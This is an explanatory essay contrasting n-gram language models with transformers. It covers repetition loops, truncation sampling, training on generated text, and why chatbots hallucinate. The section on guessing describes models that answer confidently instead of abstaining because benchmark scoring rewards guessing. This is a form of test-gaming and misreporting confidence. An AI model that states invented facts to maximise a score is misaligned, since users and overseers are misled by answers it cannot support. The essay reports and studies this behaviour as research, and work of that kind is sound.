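People who use a word once are likely to use it again soon. Cache language models, which appeared around 1990, exploit this by mixing an n-gram prediction with counts from the recent text:

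P(word | text so far) = λ × P(word | last n−1 words) + (1 − λ) × (the word's share of the recent text)

Suppose someone dictates a letter about tapirs. A trigram model prefers "taper" every time because "tapir" is rare. Adding a cache, which makes recently used words more probable, helps the model choose "tapir" once the writer has corrected the first mistake. Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) reports that a cache of three-word sequences gained almost twice as much as a cache of single words, and that caches lowered perplexity a good deal but reduced speech recognition errors much less. One likely reason for this gap is that perplexity tests use text that people wrote, while a recogniser's cache fills up with its own output. If nobody corrects "taper", the cache makes the same mistake more likely next time.

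A transformer's induction heads work much like a cache of word sequences, because they copy from earlier matches in the text. With λ = 0.9, a cache can add at most 0.1 to a word's probability, whereas a transformer has no such fixed limit.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated text from GPT-2 using beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, which held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. A transformer can loop because its context includes the earlier copies, unlike an n-gram model, which loops because its context is too short to include them.

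### Getting out of a loop

Once a loop has started, its text is known in advance, so we can calculate the chance that it continues. Chen and Wang (2026) do this in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the next few copies. If the loop is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.99, the chance of ten more copies is 0.99^100, or 37%. If each token has a probability of 0.999, the chance is 90%.

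They measured these probabilities in 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, using sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. The odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the odds for a typical token were lowest in one Llama model, at about 400 to 1, and highest in one Gemma model, at over 60 million to 1.

The usual way of picking tokens can make it impossible to leave a loop. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws at random. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.95, that token is the only one left. With p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the test passages had no point in the last ten copies of the loop where a different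 token could be drawn. Every passage had at least one such point when no tokens were discarded.

But removing a token that would end the loop makes little difference if the model would rarely have chosen it. When Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 pieces of structured output, such as tables and lists of records, 59 ended in a loop that ran to the 3,000-token limit under the recommended settings. Turning off truncation while keeping the temperature at 0.6 reduced the number only to 53. At a temperature of 1, which gives improbable tokens a better chance, it fell to 24. In this model, at least, the rising probabilities cause most of the loops, and truncation adds some.

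Programs can also penalise repeated tokens, but good text often needs to repeat them. One widely used penalty, called DRY, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations keep reusing the same expressions. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty broke one model's program code. In 22 of 30 attempts at a single task, the code reached the maximum length while its syntax kept getting worse.

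### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which leaves plenty of room for loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, looped in 30%, compared with 4% for the larger model. If the small model had learned to imitate the larger one perfectly, it would loop no more often.

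Their explanation begins with a simple maze. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, and only one branch leads to the goal. In the training examples, a walker at the junction takes the right branch with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't distinguish the right branch from the others spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding goes back every time.

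This calculation assumes that the choice depends only on the current position, as in a bigram model. But a transformer with access to its whole path behaved much the same way, reaching the goal in only 5.5% of greedy attempts, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. Greedy decoding also omits rare words for the same reason. If one common word has a probability of 10% and a hundred rarer words have 0.9% each, greedy decoding always picks the common one, although a rarer word should follow 90% of the time.

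Raising the temperature reduced looping in the maze, but it did not teach the model which branch to take. When the training walks also explored wrong branches, the model's attempts at a temperature of 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) found a similar limit in models trained to write reviews of stories. A temperature of 1 cut the rate of reasoning loops from 14.5% to 4.5%, but the model's scores agreed slightly less well with the reference scores.

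More capable models loop too, though less often. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, meant to provoke loops. The table shows how often some of the models got stuck repeating numbers or statements.

| Model | Numbers | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% |
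| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat model) | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini and Claude, both 2025 models, never looped on two ordinary sets of hard questions. Size did not explain the differences between models, since three Qwen3 reasoning models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights all looped on 27% to 31% of the problems. This suggests that the benefit of size in the AIME experiment depends on the task.

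Duan and colleagues also found that when a model's reasoning falls into a loop, the model first repeats much the same content in different words and only later repeats the exact wording. The paper on single neurons describes a related failure, "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact. N-gram models have no counterpart to these failures because they can loop only by repeating words.

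The training text probably explains part of the self-reinforcement. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one maze example in a thousand with an endless loop, the probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models repeat themselves more when their training data contains more repetition. Dropping attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced the problem. But the data can't explain everything. Pythia and GPT-Neo both trained on the Pile, yet in Vera Zúñiga's two-token test, 43% of runs ended in a self-repeating token for a small Pythia model and only 5% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. (That test may not predict how often the models loop in ordinary use.)

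### The unreliable tail

Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution avoids most loops but makes the text incoherent. With this method, GPT-2's version of the unicorn story was gibberish about talking cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together get too much probability.

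Small risks add up over a long text. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a bad token, the chance of at least one bad token in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The model then generates every later token with the bad one in its context.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain the tail as a form of smoothing. Training penalises a model without limit as the probability of the actual next token approaches zero, so the model does best to keep a little probability for everything. They write its prediction as a mixture:

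P(token | context) = λ × P*(token | context) + (1 − λ) × Q(token | context)

P* is the true distribution of text and Q is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform. This is Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation with Q in place of the shorter-context distribution. The n-gram engineer chose λ and knew both distributions, but here we can observe only the mixture. Truncated sampling is then an attempt to undo the smoothing by guessing which tokens have nonzero probability under P*.

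With λ = 0.99 and a vocabulary of 50,000, Q gives each token only 0.01/50,000, or 0.0000002. Any token with a probability well above that must be a real possibility, but top-p sampling can still remove it. GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so with p = 0.95 no other surname could follow.

The alternative that Hewitt and colleagues propose, eta-sampling, keeps every token whose probability is above a threshold η (eta):

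η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−h))

Here ε is a small constant such as 0.0009, and h is the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. If k tokens are equally likely, e^(−h) is 1/k. After "Donald", where one token has most of the probability, the threshold is 0.0009, so "Duck" is kept if its probability is 0.001. At the start of a sentence with 2,000 equally likely words, each has a probability of 0.0005. A fixed threshold of 0.0009 would reject them all, but the formula lowers the threshold to 0.000015 and keeps them.

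The researchers asked people which of two endings was more likely to belong to the same document as a given opening. In the larger of two studies, people preferred eta-sampling 53% of the time and top-p 40% of the time. The two methods scored similarly on an automatic measure of quality and variety. In another test, the researchers repeated the last three tokens of biographies five extra times and had GPT-2 continue the text. The second-largest GPT-2 model kept repeating in 47% of cases with top-p and 26% with eta-sampling. This fits Chen and Wang's later analysis, in which top-p removes the tokens that would end a loop.

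Hewitt and colleagues also smoothed a five-gram model with a uniform distribution to show what smoothing does. Its text turned to nonsense as soon as it drew a word from the uniform part, because the resulting context had never occurred in training. The example is rather unfair to n-gram smoothing, since a model with backoff would soon recover.

Their formula also assumes that predictions spread over many tokens contain less smoothing. They describe this as probably their most tenuous assumption. They argue that if a context has k equally common continuations, training must have included at least k examples of it. But if each of those continuations occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate would give all the probability to unseen words.

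Removing the tail also can't stop a model from inventing facts, because truncation removes words that don't fit the context, and an invented fact usually fits very well. Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday and gives 365 dates equal probability, with each date as one token. Each date then has a probability of 0.0027, far above the threshold of 0.00008, so eta-sampling keeps every wrong date.

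### Training on generated text

Any truncation rule also discards some rare words that fit the context. If the output later becomes training text, the next model has fewer examples of them. Riis uses variable-order n-gram models, which combine plain counts with backoff, to show that rare words disappear even without truncation. In each round, a model trains on the current text, then generates new text to replace some or all of it.

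If a word makes up a share p of the text and a model generates M words independently, the chance that the word never appears is (1 − p)^M. For a word that occurred once in M words, this is about 37%. An unsmoothed model trained only on the generated text can then never produce the word again. Each word's expected share stays the same from one round of generation and training to the next, so the process isn't biased against rare words. They disappear because a small count can fall to zero by chance and can't recover. In this simplest case, a word that starts with k occurrences out of M eventually vanishes with probability 1 − k/M. Replacing less of the text each round delays the loss but doesn't change this probability.

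Riis ran the process for 12 rounds with trigram models on about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction.

| Text replaced in each round | Different words left | Different trigrams left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86% | 72% |
| 50% | 84% | 68% |
| 100% | 47% | 21% |

Trigrams disappear faster than words because a trigram needs all three of its words in the right order. Backoff keeps the text fluent as trigrams disappear, but the model increasingly relies on shorter contexts, so distinctive prose turns generic. The effect is more drastic with greedy decoding. Even with unlimited text, a collection of greedy output can reproduce itself only if it consists entirely of loops that share no context.

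How people and programs choose what to publish can change the result, and Riis distinguishes two kinds of selection rule. If they publish whatever is typical of existing text, the collection loses all structure that an n-gram context can't capture, and a model with a longer context would gain nothing from it. If they select for correctness, quality or novelty, longer structure can survive. For example, a proof has to be valid from beginning to end, so a collection of checked proofs contains patterns far longer than three words.

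However, what remains after generated text is filtered depends on the test used to select it. Selecting Doyle-like text for continuations that would not soon need backoff to shorter contexts kept full contexts in use but made the text more repetitive. Publishing only finished proofs or working programs also removes the failed attempts and intermediate steps that a later model might need to learn how to find such proofs or programs.

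Riis does not claim that transformers follow these n-gram dynamics. The n-gram model is simple enough to solve exactly, while real training adds other forces, such as reward-based filtering and platforms amplifying some texts. Riis's more general point, which is meant to apply to transformers, is that any model trained to predict the next token moves towards the distribution of its training text, as far as its design allows, and so inherits the omissions of earlier models and editors. The finding that words are lost permanently applies less well to transformers, because they give every token some probability and can spell a rare word from smaller tokens that remain common.

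## Why do chatbots guess when they could say they do not know?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different name. All three were wrong (one real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain), and none said that it didn't know.

An n-gram model has no separate way to decline to answer. Smoothing and backoff distribute probability among the possible next words, and the probabilities must add up to 1 even after a context that never occurred in training. "I don't know" is a string of words like any other, and its probability comes from the training text. An engineer could make the program stop at any unseen context, but then it would stop in nearly every new sentence, whether the sentence was true or false.

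A base model is in much the same position as an n-gram model. Post-training changes this because developers can include example conversations in which the chatbot declines to guess, and can score declining higher than a wrong answer. Whether a chatbot states a guess therefore depends partly on what its developers rewarded.

### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests of chatbots give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, a guess never does worse on average than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If one of the possible answers must be right, at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer scores higher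 on average than abstaining.

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school and university entrance exams do. If a wrong answer costs L points, then

average score of a guess = p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
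|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. For example, scoring errors at 0 and "I don't know" at 0.75 creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for each error.

Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, a practice they call an open rubric. If the question omits it, the model has no basis for choosing the right row of the table. A model tuned for a penalty of 1 point will guess too often when the penalty is 9 points and too rarely when there is no penalty.

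Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that featured on influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. They found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including tests of science, mathematics and programming. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains invented facts can get 5 or 6, so a chatbot may score higher by inventing facts than by admitting it doesn't know.

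One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But a model could score perfectly on that measure by answering every question incorrectly and reporting 0% confidence each time.

### Telling models the penalty

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows how two small OpenAI models did with the questions alone, and with an added instruction to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

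| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. (An earlier table from Kalai and colleagues, taken from OpenAI's documentation, has different figures but shows the same pattern.) When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher.

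GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the plain questions that it answered. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than 6 percentage points, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. The model could therefore tell, to some extent, which questions it would probably get wrong.

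Kalai and colleagues then tested four larger models on the same questions, with a simple check against hallucination. The model answers twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says it doesn't know. The net score in the table is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The researchers told the models about this penalty only for the last two columns.

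| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every net score, even when the graders subtracted points without telling the models. GPT-5's net score, for example, rose from 5 to 28 then. A penalty is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile, even if the question doesn't mention it.

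Stating the rule made a difference when errors carried no penalty, because the check then no longer reduced accuracy. But the check was different in that condition, where the model had to answer every question and so picked the better of its two answers. The improvement is useful, but it isn't evidence about abstention because the model couldn't abstain.

Abstaining lowered Claude Opus 4.5's results under ordinary scoring. The model declined about a third of the plain questions, while each of the other models declined fewer than a tenth. When told to guess, it got 46% right instead of 37%.

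At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Either they were overconfident or they often answered even when their confidence was low.

### What post-training does to calibration

A base model learns to match probabilities, while reinforcement learning favours whichever response scores best. Suppose a question has three possible answers, with a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being right. When training a model to predict text, the average loss is lowest if the model gives the answers exactly those probabilities. Now suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing. A model that draws answers with the matching probabilities earns

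0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34

points on average, while one that always gives the first answer earns 0.4. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, although it is right only 40% of the time.

This is one likely reason GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. Losing calibration isn't always harmful. With a penalty of 1 for errors, always giving the first answer would earn −0.2 on average, so training would favour "I don't know". The model would then be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because it would decline far more often than its training text does, but it would state fewer falsehoods.

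Kalai and colleagues want chatbots to show behavioural calibration, which means that a chatbot answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers can test this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without adding up the model's probabilities for every possible wording of an answer.

### Signals of knowledge inside the network

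An n-gram table stores counts, which show how much evidence supports each prediction. A transformer stores no counts, but something in the network must carry similar information if GPT-5-mini can distinguish the questions it should decline. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) that a model's internal activations help to predict whether its answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before answering it. The estimates were informative, though less reliable on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

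Interpretability researchers, who study what the vectors inside a network represent, have found a more specific signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found directions in the vectors of Google's open Gemma 2 models that separate familiar names of films, songs, cities and basketball players from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" direction made the chat version decline questions about well-known names, and strengthening the "familiar" direction made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found these directions in the base model, which suggests that learning to predict text creates the signal and post-training connects it to declining.

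*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is active by default, and signals for familiar names suppress it. This can lead to a wrong answer when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

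N-gram counts have a similar weakness as a guide to hallucination, because they measure how often a corpus mentions a name but not how often it states a particular fact.

### Models that memorize their own errors

Post-training can also teach a model new falsehoods. When developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, they commonly reward only the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a response that places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects the error and answers the question correctly. Because the final answer is right, training makes the whole response more probable, including the sentence about Arizona. The nearest equivalent for an n-gram model would be to add its own output to its training text whenever the last line was right.

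Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 3,609 questions at a time. One set was about stories and articles, on which the models first received further training. The other was general trivia from TriviaQA. A language model picked out false statements in the reasoning of responses that reached the right final answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question alongside three other plausible options. The researchers compared how often each trained model chose its own false statement just before the training step that rewarded it and at later stages of training.

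To allow for general effects of training, they did the same with false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set.

| Increase in choosing the false statement (percentage points) | Rewarded | Never rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | 5.66 | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 4.01 | −0.13 |
| Average | 4.83 | 0.17 |

The increase appeared in all six models. It was nearly the same for statements the model later retracted in its working, differing by at most 0.18 points in any model. A second pass through the training questions didn't generally erase the memorized statements. A standard penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

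Memorization was strongest on the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from how the training method, GRPO, assigns credit. It samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and in its standard form divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If only one of eight responses is right, it gets a credit of about 2.6, whereas if seven are right, each of them gets about 0.38. A false statement in the only right response to a hard question can therefore get about seven times as much reinforcement as one in a right response to a question that the model usually gets right.

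The training also made models less likely to reject these statements. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option and was the correct choice, models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward. The largest drop was from 42% to 24%, for the biggest Qwen model on the stories and articles.

The experiment provides good evidence that the reward causes the increase, because unrewarded statements from the same models hardly changed. But choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against reading their scores as rates of hallucination in ordinary use. However, they also found that the models' probability of generating the statements rose sharply. The average effect is only about five points, but it applies to many statements, because between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' working contained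 something false.

### Hallucination and abstention in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, contains difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It uses the same net score as the SimpleQA experiment, so models lose no points for abstaining. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, it found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

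Scores have since risen a great deal. The table shows the most accurate model at three dates in 2026. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the accuracy and the net score. The last column includes partial answers.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
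| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The first two rows come from earlier rankings by Artificial Analysis. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the last row shows results from a harder test. Even so, Fable 5.2 made about half as many errors as Fable 5.1. The share of questions without a full answer stayed the same, so most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly rather than from declining more often.

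The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Fable 5.2's rate is over 50%, since about 12 of every 21 such responses were wrong. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. When these models don't know an answer, they nearly always decline or give only part of it.

This rate can mislead on its own. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that declines 96 questions and gets 4 wrong has a rate of 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, currently ranks third. In September, another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Low rates for small models are not so surprising because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge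 how reliable its answer is.

Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI reported that its hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that OpenAI's documentation gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions.

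Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without reference material. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Although the two scores are close, a user who needs reliable answers might well prefer Mythos 5 because it abstains more often.

### Would different grading be enough?

Right-or-wrong scoring clearly gives a test-taker that wants the highest score a reason to guess. But the evidence that leaderboards cause chatbots to guess is indirect. Kalai and colleagues showed that a particular check lowers accuracy, but they didn't train otherwise identical models under different grading rules to see whether one guessed less.

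Developers can also disregard the leaderboards. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Anthropic's main measure for factual questions is already the net score, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of its reports. Three of the four people who wrote the *Nature* paper work or have worked for OpenAI, which can penalise errors in its own training however public benchmarks score them.

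Models also start guessing without being rewarded for it. A base model produces plausible answers to questions about facts it has never seen, as the theorem about facts that appear only once predicts. Grading can at most explain why post-training preserves or strengthens this tendency.

A model must also be able to estimate its chance of being right. The four models that scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 had been given the rules, so stating the incentive was not enough. The proposed remedy could still work, since the test involved no training with such penalties, and models trained with them might do better.

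Long answers are harder to grade than short ones. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that it contains no errors is only 36%. If a single error makes the answer wrong and the stated threshold is 75%, the model should make at most five claims. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more natural to count the errors, and that their three categories leave out hedged answers such as "probably 1994". They also note that users rarely say how much harm an error would do them. An invented acronym, for example, does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

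Finally, changing the score for the final answer would not stop a model from memorizing false statements in its reasoning. A developer would have to check the reasoning sentence by sentence, which is a lot of work when it is long. It is also unclear how to treat a false statement that the model later corrects. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorize such statements as strongly as any others. But penalizing them might discourage models from trying out an idea and then rejecting it, which helps them solve math and programming problems.

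## What can transformers do, and get wrong, that n-gram models cannot?

Some n-gram errors come from the model's design, so no amount of training text removes them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two unfinished sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". A trigram model's context is "out of" in both sentences, so it must give the same probabilities for the next word in both.

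Let h be the probability it gives "her mind" after "out of", and s the probability it gives "his mind". It gets the first sentence wrong with probability 1 − h and the second with probability 1 − s. If the two sentences are equally common,

error rate = ½ × (1 − h) + ½ × (1 − s) = 1 − (h + s) ÷ 2 ≥ ½

because h and s can't add up to more than 1. Always choosing "her mind" gets every sentence about a man wrong, and choosing at random gets half of both kinds wrong. Smoothing only changes h and s, and the bound holds for all values of them. This differs from the theorem about facts that appear only once, where the model errs because its training text lacks the answer. Here the training text could contain both sentences a million times.

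A larger n would help, but the model would need far more training text. Including "She" requires eight words of context, and therefore a nine-gram model. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 5 × 10³⁸ possible nine-word sequences, compared with eight trillion three-word ones. If the writer adds "by the end of the week" after "was", the model needs n = 15. Even then, it would need separate examples of "My aunt lost it and was completely out of". Matches in real text are much shorter than this. Infini-gram's longest matches, for example, had a median length of only six tokens.

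A transformer's attention can reach from "of" back to "She" across any number of words within the context limit, and the same weights work for every sentence of this kind. The proof therefore doesn't apply to transformers, though they may still choose the wrong pronoun.

### What learned word vectors changed

An n-gram table also treats any two different words as equally unlike, a weakness that gets worse with a longer context. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) point out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a model that has seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should find "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely. An n-gram model learns almost nothing about the second sentence from the first. It can only build new sentences by what they call "gluing" short overlapping pieces of old ones.

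They gave each word a vector of 30 to 100 numbers, which the network learned as it learned to predict text. The network joined the vectors of the preceding words end to end, passed them through a small layer and, like a transformer, ended with a softmax.

A toy version with a vector of two numbers for each word shows how a network can use evidence from one context in another. Suppose the training text contains "horse drank" and "lorry skidded", but "camel" never comes before either verb. The vector for "camel" is close to that for "horse" because both words follow "rode the" and "fed the". From the "horse" and "lorry" examples, the network has learned to score "drank" as 4 times the first number in the preceding word's vector minus 4 times the second. "Skidded", the only alternative here, always scores 0.

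| Previous word | Vector | Score for "drank" | Probability of "drank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (0.9, 0.1) | 3.2 | 96% |
| camel | (0.8, 0.1) | 2.8 | 94% |
| lorry | (0.1, 0.9) | −3.2 | 4% |

Brown and colleagues' class-based n-gram models had done something similar by sorting words into groups whose members shared counts. But a word was either in a group or not, whereas vectors can be similar to any degree and in several respects at once.

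Vectors also make longer contexts affordable. One of the networks had about 5.8 million weights for five-word sequences, of which 1.2 × 10²¹ were possible with its vocabulary of 16,383 words. Another word of context would have added about a million weights, while the number of possible sequences would have grown 16,383-fold. On the Brown corpus, with 800,000 words of training text, a longer context helped the network but hardly helped the n-gram model. (The table shows perplexity on new text, where lower is better.)

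| | Two words of context | Four words of context |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Kneser–Ney | 323 | 321 |
| Neural network | 293 | 279 |

This network came long before transformers, and with two words of context it would have failed on "her mind" just as a trigram model does. Transformers combine learned vectors with a long context. They also adjust each word's vector to the words before it. This addresses a weakness that Bengio and colleagues noted in their own model, which gave a word with several meanings only one vector.

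A neural network represents contexts as learned vectors, so a new context can be more or less similar to familiar ones, whereas an n-gram model treats a sequence as either seen in training or unseen. The share of word sequences that occur only once therefore greatly overstates how much of a new text is unfamiliar to the network. Similarity doesn't help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, though, and it can cause errors if the network substitutes a fact about someone similar for one it lacks.

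### Do language models only recombine their training text?

Critics of language models often call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. People use it to make several claims, the most literal of which is that a model joins up pieces of its training text. This is true of an n-gram model without smoothing but false of transformers, which write pairs of tokens that their training text doesn't contain and can copy an invented name from the prompt.

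In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the stronger claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, can explain everything a model does. They described invented languages to the models in plain English, without example sentences. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so following familiar word patterns often led to the wrong answer. One test compared mentioning something in the prompt with telling the model to use it. A cache model, which makes recently used words more probable, would react to both in the same way.

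Each rule was run 50 times on each of five models: GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The base model's output also shifted toward what the rules required, though less strongly.

This is good evidence against the claim as Zimmerman and colleagues define it, since no table of word sequences could contain the answers. It doesn't show what the models do instead. Their training text presumably includes many descriptions of languages and instructions with their results, so they may have learned a general way of applying such descriptions. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that nearly all of this behaviour is pattern matching if a "pattern" can be at any level of abstraction. They present their result as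 proof that some abstraction exists, and don't claim that the models have human-like understanding.

Mathematics is a harder test. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, that refuted the widely held assumption that solving it takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm without human input. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step.

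The models can't have copied these results whole, because nobody had proved them before. The checker also rules out text that only sounds like a proof. Blindly recombining text and checking each attempt couldn't have produced the proofs either. Even if an n-gram model gave every token of a 5,000-token proof a generous probability of 0.1, it would write that proof about once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

But a correct proof reveals little about how the network found it. The systems behind such results have also been trained with reinforcement learning and may make many attempts, so their success doesn't show what next-token prediction can achieve alone. Every proof by a human mathematician also recombines known definitions and rules of inference, so a sceptic who calls the network's proofs recombination hasn't identified a limitation.

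Measuring novelty doesn't settle the matter either. N-gram novelty measures new wording rather than new ideas. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares texts by meaning, but its scores are relative and can't show where a passage came from.

### Facts learned in one direction

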